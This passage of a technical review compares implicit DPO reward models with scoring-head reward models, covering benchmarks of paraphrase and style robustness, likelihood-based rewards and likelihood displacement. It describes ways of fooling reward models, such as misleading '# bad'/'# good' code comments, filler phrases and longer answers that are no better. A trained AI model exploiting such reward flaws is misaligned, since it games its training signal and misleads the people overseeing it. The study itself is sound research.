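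The further terms could well help an implicit reward model. Suppose that training on "Yes" over "No" changes only the representation of the prompt, $h_x$, and leaves the unembedding matrix alone. The step then moves $h_x$ along $U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}$, and the raw score of "Sure" changes in proportion to

$$\langle U_{\text{Sure}},\; U_{\text{Yes}} - U_{\text{No}}\rangle$$

This formula has the same form as the one for the explicit model, with rows of the unembedding matrix in place of the hidden representations. If the four rows equaled the four representations in the first table, the raw scores of "Sure" and "Nope" would change by +1.8 and −1.6, so "Sure" would gain the same lead of 3.4 over "Nope" as in the explicit model. In a real language model, the size of this effect depends on how well the difference between the rows for "Yes" and "No" also separates "Sure" from "Nope".

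*Unintentional Unalignment* didn't hold the representations fixed, and it found that the geometry of the unembedding matrix affects how DPO changes the probabilities of answers. So the exact tie in Razin's theorem results from the theorem's assumptions, and a fully trained implicit model can learn something about tokens that never appeared in its training answers.

This evidently didn't help enough in the agree-or-disagree experiment, where fully trained models still got nearly every paraphrased pair wrong. The chat experiment is harder to interpret because the implicit models ranked paraphrases somewhat better than chance, which could be due either to changes in the representations or to tokens that the paraphrases share with the training answers.

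A direct test would be to train two implicit reward models on the same chat preferences, updating only the unembedding matrix in one and all parameters in the other, and compare their accuracy on paraphrases. If the two did about equally well, the theory with fixed representations would describe practice well. If the fully trained model did much better, the terms the theory leaves out would explain much of what implicit reward models get right.

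## How far scoring heads themselves depend on wording

Explicit reward models also lose accuracy when the wording changes. The small ones trained by Razin and colleagues lost 6.5 points on paraphrased chat answers, and leading public reward models have the same weakness.

A scoring head's scores can depend on wording because of two faults. The network may give two wordings of the same answer very different hidden representations, which makes it easy for the head to score them differently. Or the representations may be fine, but the head has learned to reward a feature other than quality, such as length. Rewording both answers in the same way mostly tests for unstable representations. To test whether a head rewards style, researchers give the worse answer the more attractive style.

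### Rewording the inputs

*reWordBench* applies its 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench and tests ten models from the top of the December 2024 RewardBench leaderboard. Seven had scoring heads (3 to 27 billion parameters), three were generative (8 and 70 billion), and none was a DPO model.

Some transformations use a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text, or encoding the prompt in Rot-13, which shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Others imitate the noise of real use, with paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, typing errors, or homoglyphs (characters that look like ordinary letters but have a different code, such as the Cyrillic "е"). The rest target code, mathematics or safety. This table shows accuracy before and after some of the transformations, in per cent, for three models with scoring heads and one generative model:

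| Transformation | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| One word deleted per text | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 83 → 79 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Homoglyphs | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Prompt in Rot-13 | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 79 → 60 | 95 → 86 |
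| Mathematics, formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Code, misleading comments | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

Skywork 8B lost 16 points on paraphrases, more than twice the loss in Razin's experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because *reWordBench* paraphrased the prompts as well as the answers. These models also led the RewardBench leaderboard, so their accuracy before paraphrasing may partly reflect overfitting to that benchmark.

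Replacing letters with homoglyphs tests the representation almost in isolation, because a human reader sees no change but the text breaks into different and much rarer tokens. All four models fell to between 53 and 63 per cent, presumably because the network could no longer recognise many of the words.

The result for misleading comments looks the most dramatic but is the least informative about phrasing. This test added the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one. The comments don't change how the programs behave, but they make claims about quality, which evidently influenced the models' scores. When both programs got "# bad", Skywork 8B stayed at 93 per cent.

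The swapped formats exploit a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, in which every correct solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Razin's explicit models ranked 98.8 per cent of these pairs correctly after training on mathematics, and this cue may have helped them. When *reWordBench* exchanged the two formats, Skywork 8B fell from 95 to 73 per cent. A model that ranked solutions by format alone would have fallen to about 5 per cent, so Skywork 8B mostly relied on something else. InternLM2 20B's accuracy didn't depend on the cue at all.

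The scoring-head model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Appending meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent. Scores often changed a lot even when the ranking of responses stayed the same, which could make reinforcement learning less stable because it uses the scores themselves.

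### Wrong answers in an attractive style

*RM-Bench* tests whether style can outweigh a subtle error. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers, right and wrong, so authorship seldom reveals which answer is better. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers per problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

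Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the three where the right answer has the more elaborate style, Normal accuracy covers the three where the styles match, and Hard accuracy covers the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

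| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B (earlier version) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |

Among the 20 best models on the benchmark, 13 had a Hard accuracy below 50 per cent. They would have done better by guessing.

Accuracy varied widely by subject. Skywork 8B's Hard accuracy was 34 per cent on chat, 28 on mathematics and 31 on code. Given its overall Hard figure, that implies about 93 per cent on safety, where one answer refuses and the other complies. Style barely affected InternLM2 20B's accuracy in mathematics (65 per cent Easy, 67 Hard), which fits its result with the swapped formats. In chat, its accuracy fell from 92 per cent on Easy to 24 on Hard.

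Part of the chat result may reflect reasonable behaviour. Short chat answers in *RM-Bench* have about 40 tokens and detailed ones 350 or more, because GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the long ones. A long answer with one factual error can contain more correct information than a correct summary, and some readers would prefer the long answer. The cleanest comparison is between a correct answer in plain text and a wrong one with Markdown, since both are detailed. However, Hard accuracy averages this comparison with two others that involve the short answers.

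### Why a head learns to reward style

*RM-Bench* gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored a correct one-sentence answer, which mentions quantum superposition, at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, so the longer, wrong answer ranked above the correct one.

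Preference data can teach a scoring head to rank a long wrong answer above a short correct one. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70 per cent of the training pairs in which nothing else separates the two. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the head scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Suppose also that, when a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one, the representation contains only enough evidence of the error for 60 per cent confidence. That evidence favours the correct answer by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the long wrong answer still scores 0.44 higher overall.

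This is a sensible guess on data like the training data, where longer answers do tend to be preferred. It is no longer sensible when a language model trains against the head, because the model can make its answers longer without making them better. The example also suggests why style mattered so little on safety. The representation clearly distinguishes refusing from complying, so content outweighs any preference for length.

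A scoring head can't recover a distinction that is missing from the representation. Nemotron 340B, for instance, returns separate scores for correctness and verbosity, which should keep length from affecting the correctness score. But on the mathematics and code portions of *RM-Bench*, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

The loss function may add to the problem. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that, for the same ranking error, a training pair changes the head less if its two answers have similar hidden representations. Pairs that differ by one wrong word will often have similar representations, so they probably change the head less than pairs that differ in length and layout. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) studies this bias and proposes a normalised loss, NormBT, to counter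 it.

Length and Markdown are the best-known cues, but there are others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and overlapping words. *One Bias After Another* (2026) looked for a subtler cue, whether one particular language model would be unusually likely to write the text compared with other models. This explained about 1 per cent of the variation in reward ranks on average, but 4 to 16 per cent for individual reward models. Some explicit reward models therefore also respond a little to likelihood.

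### How DPO models compare

The finding in *RM-Bench* that DPO models outperform scoring heads comes from 13-billion-parameter Tülu models trained on the same four preference datasets, once with a scoring head and once with DPO. Each cell gives the Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy in per cent:

| Training data | Scoring head | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 / 61.4 / 49.7 | 53.6 / 63.0 / 69.6 |
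| StackExchange | 86.7 / 60.3 / 23.7 | 79.5 / 63.0 / 37.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5 / 55.5 / 45.4 | 86.7 / 64.3 / 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.0 / 54.2 / 15.5 | 82.8 / 60.2 / 29.5 |
| Average | 76.1 / 57.9 / 33.6 | 75.7 / 62.6 / 40.4 |

With matching styles, the DPO model was more accurate than the model with a scoring head on all four datasets. Their sensitivity to style did not differ as consistently. After training on Nectar, the DPO model lost 61 points between Easy and Hard, while the model with a scoring head lost 16. After training on HH-RLHF, the DPO model did better on Hard than on Easy, so it favoured plain answers. The choice of preference data seems to matter at least as much here as how the score is computed.

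The DPO models' lead comes mostly from chat, where it averages about 10 points, compared with 2 or less in the other subjects. This is surprising because explicit models did better on chat in the experiments by Razin and by Lin. But the chat pairs in *RM-Bench* test only whether a model prefers a correct answer to a similar one with a factual error. Sensitivity to particular tokens could help here. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" directly changes a term in an implicit score, but it affects a scoring head's output only if it shifts the representation of the whole answer. Nobody has tested this explanation, and four pairs of models are a small sample.

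*RM-Bench* attributes the DPO models' advantage to the reference model. Scoring the same models without it lowered their average accuracy from 59.6 to 50.1 per cent. This is consistent with the finding that implicit reward models work without a reference model, because Razin and Swamy trained theirs without one from the start. The Tülu models were trained with a reference model, and removing it only for the test left raw log probability as the score, which is strongly biased against long answers.

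### Newer tests

The accuracies above are for reward models from 2024, but researchers are still working on the problem of style. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* and *BiasReducer* both used *RM-Bench* to test new ways of removing bias from reward models. *BiasReducer* adds two other tests. JudgeBiasBench covers seven superficial qualities, including an authoritative tone, assertiveness and flattery, and Arena-StyleConflict consists of pairs in which style and preference conflict.

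Benchmark designers have also become more careful about accidental cues like the LaTeX boxes in RewardBench. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell preferred from rejected answers by style alone, using the frequencies of 150 function words or basic statistics such as sentence length. It also paraphrased every answer to check whether the reward models' preferences changed.

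*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) extends paraphrase tests to vision-language models that judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. In one setting, rewording the instruction made general-purpose models such as Llama 4 Scout switch their verdicts between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Two dedicated reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were much more stable, so training for the task seems to help more than model size. According to the paper, a model can be accurate on average and still contradict itself when the wording changes.

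Some reward models are less sensitive to wording. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed their scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Process reward models usually learn to predict whether steps are correct rather than which answer people prefer, so they may be less likely to reward style.

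### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

The most direct remedy is to penalise a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently. *reWordBench* tried this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which each answer has human ratings instead of a rival. Llama 3 70B paraphrased each answer $y$ as $\tilde y$, and training then minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

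Here $s$ is the human rating, and $\alpha$, set to 10, determines how much equal scores matter. The table compares a standard model with the penalised one, in per cent:

| RewardBench category | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Points lost on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
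| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The penalty raised accuracy on transformed pairs by 3 to 4 points in every category except safety, even though most of the transformations don't resemble paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points. *reWordBench* suggests that the original accuracy partly reflects overfitting, in which case some of this drop isn't a real loss.

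The penalty brings little or no gain in accuracy on the paraphrases themselves in Chat and Chat Hard. Subtracting each model's loss on paraphrases from its original accuracy gives about 89 per cent for both models on Chat. On Chat Hard, it gives 64 per cent for the standard model and 60 per cent for the penalised one. The penalised model is more consistent on Chat Hard mainly because it starts out less accurate.

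In a practical test, a language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Llama 3 70B judged the picks and preferred the penalised model's, with a win rate of up to 59 per cent. Llama had also written the training paraphrases, so it may favour wording that resembles its own. *reWordBench* checked that length wasn't responsible. Among picks of nearly equal length, the penalised model won 57 or 58 per cent of comparisons, though only 52 per cent when the team used the picks to train a new language model.

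This remedy requires a paraphrase of every training answer, and the paraphraser's mistakes carry over into the reward model. If a paraphrase drops a warning, the penalty trains the reward model to score the answer the same with or without it. The remedy also doesn't directly address the bias that *RM-Bench* measures. Llama was instructed to keep the style of the original, so the reward model never learned to give the same score to a list and a paragraph with the same content.

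### Keeping scores centred on zero

Hong and colleagues change the loss but not the data. They write an explicit score as the product of the head's length, the hidden representation's length, and the cosine of the angle between them. In their training runs, the head's length stayed close to 1, while the representations of chosen and rejected answers kept moving apart. They attribute overfitting to the growing spread in the representations' lengths. This differs from Razin's calculation, which holds the representations fixed, though the head could still have changed direction while its length stayed nearly constant.

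Their remedy adds the squared average score of each training batch to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) + r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\right)^2$$

$|B|$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the average score, so the penalty pulls it toward zero.

Hong and colleagues argue that this penalty restrains extreme scores, but the formula does so only indirectly, since a batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty. The formula's gradient pushes all scores in a batch by the same amount. The paper instead gives a gradient proportional to each answer's own score, which would fit a penalty on the sum of the squared scores. The paper's measurements show that the method reduces the spread in the lengths of the representations, even if the explanation is incomplete.

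The penalised reward models did better than the standard ones on UltraFeedback with new prompts, with answers from four new language models, and with both. Preferences from an existing reward model counted as correct in these tests. For models with 8 billion parameters trained on better data, the penalty improved accuracy on *RM-Bench* by more than 5 per cent. A language model trained against the penalised reward model wrote answers that were 40 per cent shorter and won 7 per cent more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

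The penalty needs no new data and adds only $\lambda$ to tune. The shorter answers suggest that it weakens the reward for length. But it can't remove a preference that the data support, because a head can reward length and still have an average score of zero. Answers from new language models are also a response shift, so these tests don't isolate robustness to paraphrase.

### Varying style in the training data

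If a head learns from preference data to favor long answers, adding pairs in which style doesn't predict quality should weaken that preference. The developer rewrites answers in other styles without changing their content, then trains on the rewrites with the original labels or ratings.

*reWordBench* tested a simple version of this, adding paraphrases as extra training answers, with the same ratings as the originals. The average accuracy loss under all transformations fell from 15.3 to 12.2 points on Chat and from 20.7 to 18.2 on Reasoning. The explicit penalty reduced these losses more, to 7.9 and 15.8 points, but original accuracy suffered less with the added paraphrases, by 0.6 and 1.4 points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* goes further, using a causal model of what makes an answer good to decide how to alter the training answers.

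A fair test of such training compares two rewrites of the same answer. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) has a language model lengthen an answer without changing its content, and then shorten the result. Comparing these two rewrites is better than comparing the long one with the original, because both contain the rewriting model's habits of phrasing. The paper reports that length does not affect the scores of its own reward model in this test, and that this model, which is trained with regularisation, is more sensitive to whether an answer stays on topic.

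Rewriting works only for the features the developer thinks to vary. A head trained on answers of many lengths may still reward bold type or a confident tone. Training on rewrites can also make a reward model ignore length and layout altogether, so that it can't distinguish answers that follow a request for a short reply or a list from answers that don't.

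## Likelihood scores as a training signal

Scoring heads have weaknesses too, but they still tend to rank chat answers more accurately than implicit reward models trained on the same preferences. Developers use likelihood scores anyway because every language model trained with DPO already provides an implicit reward, so they don't have to train a separate reward model. The score is also a sum over tokens, so it can credit individual parts of an answer, while a scoring head normally returns one number for the whole answer.

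### A model that labels its own pairs

In iterative DPO, the developer trains a language model on human preferences, then has it answer each new prompt several times. A reward model scores the answers, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same prompt form a new preference pair. The developer trains the language model on these pairs with DPO and repeats the cycle. The language model's own implicit reward can also be used to score the answers, so the loop doesn't need a separate reward model.

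Lin and colleagues tested what this costs. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a different set of prompts, using either a scoring-head model or the implicit reward to label the pairs. The table shows how often the resulting model's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, in per cent, after a correction for length:

| Labels from | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
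|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The two extra rounds added 3.8 points with explicit labels and 1.0 with implicit ones, a large difference for two reward models whose ranking accuracy usually differs by only a few points. One possible reason is that the implicit reward came from the same model being trained. If this model scores a certain kind of answer too highly, its labels repeat the mistake and the next round reinforces it. A separately trained reward model may not make the same mistake. This would also fit *D2PO*'s finding that a scoring-head model and a separate DPO model were about equally useful as labellers.

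Lin and colleagues ran this test on only one small model, and both the prompts and the answers changed during training. The test shows weaker generalisation overall, but not how much of that weakening comes from wording.

### Why small margins slow training

Reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves as well as their order. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, sample answers and make each one more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the average for that prompt, $\bar r(x)$. The expected update follows

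$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

If every answer gets the same reward, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. The gradient with respect to the first answer's logit is then $p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$. A reward model that always ranks the better answer first, but by only 0.01, therefore produces a gradient a hundred times smaller than it would if the gap were 1.

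Razin and colleagues measured this separation as the reward margin, the absolute difference between two answers' scores divided by the spread of the model's scores. They found larger margins for explicit models in every category:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 1.014 | 0.813 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 0.976 | 0.763 |
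| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.807 | 0.726 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 1.602 | 1.377 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 1.667 | 1.035 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.755 | 0.604 |

In the two-answer example, margins of 1.014 and 0.813 give gradients of 0.25 and 0.20 when $p$ is one half, so the implicit model's update is about 20 per cent smaller. Razin and colleagues cite their own earlier proofs that low reward variance makes the training objective flat. Variance depends on the margins, because the average squared difference between two independently drawn scores is twice their variance.

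Multiplying all the scores by a constant enlarges the gradients of either kind of model but doesn't change the normalised margin, because the spread grows by the same factor. A low normalised margin suggests that much of the spread comes from differences between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes these differences.

After chat training, the explicit models had larger margins on mathematics and code but lower ranking accuracy. Reinforcement learning with their scores might therefore move faster, but more often in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues measured these margins on fixed pairs and did not train policies against the models, so the effect on speed is unknown.

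### Scoring each step of a solution

Process reward models help locate mistakes in a solution, but labelling the solution's steps for training is expensive. Math-Shepherd labels them automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 extra samples.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoided this labelling by using an implicit reward model. They trained it only on whether complete solutions were correct, then took the log ratio of each step's tokens as the score of that step. Adding up the ratios as far as token $t$ gives a score for the unfinished solution, which satisfies

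$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average of the final scores that the reference model's continuations would get. It lies between their ordinary average and their maximum, and moves towards the maximum as $\beta$ gets smaller. If half the continuations would score 1 and half 0, the partial score is 0.62 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.97 when $\beta$ is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used.

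This equation holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it doesn't guarantee that the step scores are good. Since $\exp(r/\beta)$ equals $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaging it over the reference model's continuations cancels everything after token $t$. The step scores are therefore consistent with the model's final scores, even when those final scores are wrong.

The experiments are better evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, all written by Llama 3.1 8B. Three language models then wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked one, judging each solution by its worst step. Averaged over the three language models and, where solutions were picked, the three sample sizes, the accuracies were:

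| How the solution was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| No selection | 39.1% |
| Likelihood under Llama 3.1 8B, without reward training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems | 47.8% |
| Implicit reward model trained with DPO | 50.4% |

The implicit approach beat Math-Shepherd, which needed at least 38 times as much computation for data collection and training. But an ordinary chat model's likelihoods alone provided about 60 per cent of the improvement over no selection. Much of the success may therefore come from mathematical knowledge already in the language model.

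Llama 3.1 8B was the best scorer after DPO, but it solved only 25.8 per cent of the test problems, down from 45.2 per cent before DPO. This supports, on realistic problems, the claim that an implicit reward model can identify correct answers without being good at writing them. A developer may therefore need one copy of the model for scoring and another for answering.

Running a reference model also made generating and scoring the solutions take 10 to 50 per cent longer than with an ordinary process reward model. Yuan and colleagues found that they could leave the reference model out with little or no loss of accuracy, at least when they started from a model that had already had preference training.

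### Updating the scores during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers move away from its training data. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, dealt with this by retraining an implicit process reward model continually. Their method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one language model: the policy, the implicit reward model and a fixed reference model. Each training step then works like this:

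1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 mathematics or coding problems.
2. A program compares mathematical answers with the known result and runs code against test cases. The developer drops problems that were too easy or too hard.
3. The implicit reward model learns from these results to give correct solutions higher total scores.
4. Each token gets credit for the implicit rewards from that point on, plus the result for the complete solution, both measured against the other solutions to the same problem.
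5. The policy is updated to make tokens with positive credit more likely.

After 240 steps, the policy's scores on seven benchmarks averaged 41.0 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent for a policy trained only on the results for complete solutions. (The paper gives the second average as 36.9, which doesn't match its individual scores.) Scores rose by an average of 3.3 points on the five mathematics benchmarks and 1.8 on the two for code. PRIME also reached the same training reward with 2.5 times fewer samples.

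Continual updating mattered a great deal. Cui and colleagues also tried a reward model trained beforehand on additional solutions, and it did worse than one that started as a plain copy of the policy and learned during training. PRIME depends little on robustness to wording, because its reward model keeps learning from the policy's current phrasing and the program that checks the results limits the damage from a bad token score.

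Other researchers have adapted the idea to tasks with many rounds of action or conversation. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains step scores from pairs of complete attempts with a DPO-style loss, and notes that PRIME works only for tasks with a binary outcome. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns rather than single tokens, citing theoretical work suggesting that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data well but often generalise poorly.

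### The probability of a known answer

When a problem comes with a reference answer, there is another way to turn likelihood into a reward. The language model writes out its reasoning $z$, and the developer computes the probability of the reference answer $a^*$ after it:

$$R = \pi(a^* \mid x, z) \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \ln \pi(a^* \mid x, z)$$

This method gives reasoning a high reward if it makes the known answer likely, so it needs no program to check answers. That makes it attractive in fields such as medicine or law, where correct answers can take many forms. The method doesn't use an implicit reward, because its formula has no reference model and the answer never varies.

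*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that uses the plain probability of the reference answer as the reward. If there is only one correct way to write the answer, this reward equals the chance that the model would answer correctly after its reasoning, so training has the same objective as with a checker but less random noise. If there are several ways, the reward undercounts correct answers, so reasoning that leads the model to write "0.5" gets little reward when the reference is "1/2".

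*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) bases the reward on how likely the model is to produce the reference answer given the answer it wrote. An equivalent answer with different wording should get partial or nearly full credit. That depends on the model treating the two answers as equivalent, so its sensitivity to wording can still affect the reward.

Long answers cause a different problem because their probabilities are close to zero. Suppose better reasoning raises the probability of each token in a 100-token answer from 0.5 to 0.6. The probability of the whole answer rises only from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 7 × 10⁻²³, but its natural logarithm rises by 18. *RLPR* (2025) avoids the tiny products by averaging the token probabilities. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the logarithm. It replaces the model's answer with the true answer and scores that answer given the model's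 reasoning.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these variants on two 3-billion-parameter models. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of problems solved when the model always picks the most likely next token, and the second is the percentage when it samples at random from its probabilities:

| Model and dataset | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability | Log probability |
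|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

When models always choose the most likely token, all three rewards work about equally well on mathematics. When answers are sampled, models trained on log probability score 7 to 13 points lower than those trained on the right-or-wrong reward. The logarithm gives a severe penalty when a model assigns the reference answer almost no probability, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers. Sampling then produces a wrong answer more often.

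On long proofs and general instructions, plain probability mostly failed, as expected from the arithmetic. Log probability did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, but only because the models stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and interventions that kept it long made the results worse. Success on these tasks was also measured by the probability of the reference text, which a model could raise just by learning the dataset's phrasing, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the models' own proofs improved.

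### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely. Its loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the paper calls the effect benign if these are as good as the preferred answer and catastrophic if they are much worse.

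Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely, even when the training uses a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" also lost nearly all of its probability, but to variants such as lowercase "yes".

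The geometry of the unembedding matrix, which can help what a model learns about "Yes" carry over to "Sure", can also cause displacement. Suppose training changes only the hidden representation of the prompt, and the rows have two numbers each, of which the first stands for agreement:

| Token | Row | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 |
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 |

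The difference between the rows for "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −0.5), and each token's raw score changes in proportion to the inner product of its row with that difference. "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards agreement. The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both. In full training, the row for "No" also changes, which raises its score, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

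Displacement affects scoring as well as writing. An implicit reward is positive for answers that gained probability and negative for those that lost it. In the OLMo example, "No" gets a negative score and "Yes" a positive one, so the reward model would rank the opposite of the preferred answer first, even though it ranks the training pair correctly.

For longer answers, *Unintentional Unalignment* predicts displacement from the hidden representations used to predict each token, $h_k^+$ for the chosen answer and $h_l^-$ for the rejected one:

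$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^+, \sum_l h_l^- \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^+ \Big\|^2$$

A higher score means the network represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict how much probability the preferred answers lost.

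In the most worrying result, training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B each wrote two answers to every request and were then trained with DPO to prefer refusing. Refusal rates on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on new requests. For over 70 per cent of the requests, both answers had been refusals, and training the models to prefer one refusal over another shifted probability towards compliance, much as with "No" and "Never".

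Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also helped, but increased refusals less than filtering did. These remedies are relevant to iterative DPO, where both answers in a pair come from the same model and may be very similar. Labelling the pairs with an explicit reward model doesn't remove this risk, because the developer still trains on them with DPO.

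### Mathematics, code and changed wording

Likelihood scores have their best results in mathematics and code, but most of these results say little about rewording:

| Use | Successful on | Answers reworded in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking after chat training (Razin and colleagues) | Mathematics and code from other sources | Chat answers only |
| Picking solutions (Yuan and colleagues) | Mathematics | No |
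| Rewarding tokens (Cui and colleagues) | Mathematics and code | No |
| Reference-answer probability (Kwiatkowski and colleagues) | Mathematics with short answers | No |

Yuan's experiment is the closest to a test of how changes in wording affect these reward models in mathematics. The reward model was trained on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but it also improved the results of two other models. Mistral 7B rose from 9.6 to 28.8 per cent with 64 samples, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 63.2 to 72.2 per cent. The three models presumably phrase their solutions somewhat differently. Razin's implicit reward models, however, fell to chance level when they were tested on a different collection of mathematics solutions.

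The two results don't necessarily conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained on far more solutions and compared answers written by the same model, while each pair in Razin's test compared a human solution with a machine's. Training on more phrasings may be enough to make likelihood scores useful in mathematics, where notation also limits how differently people can write the same step.

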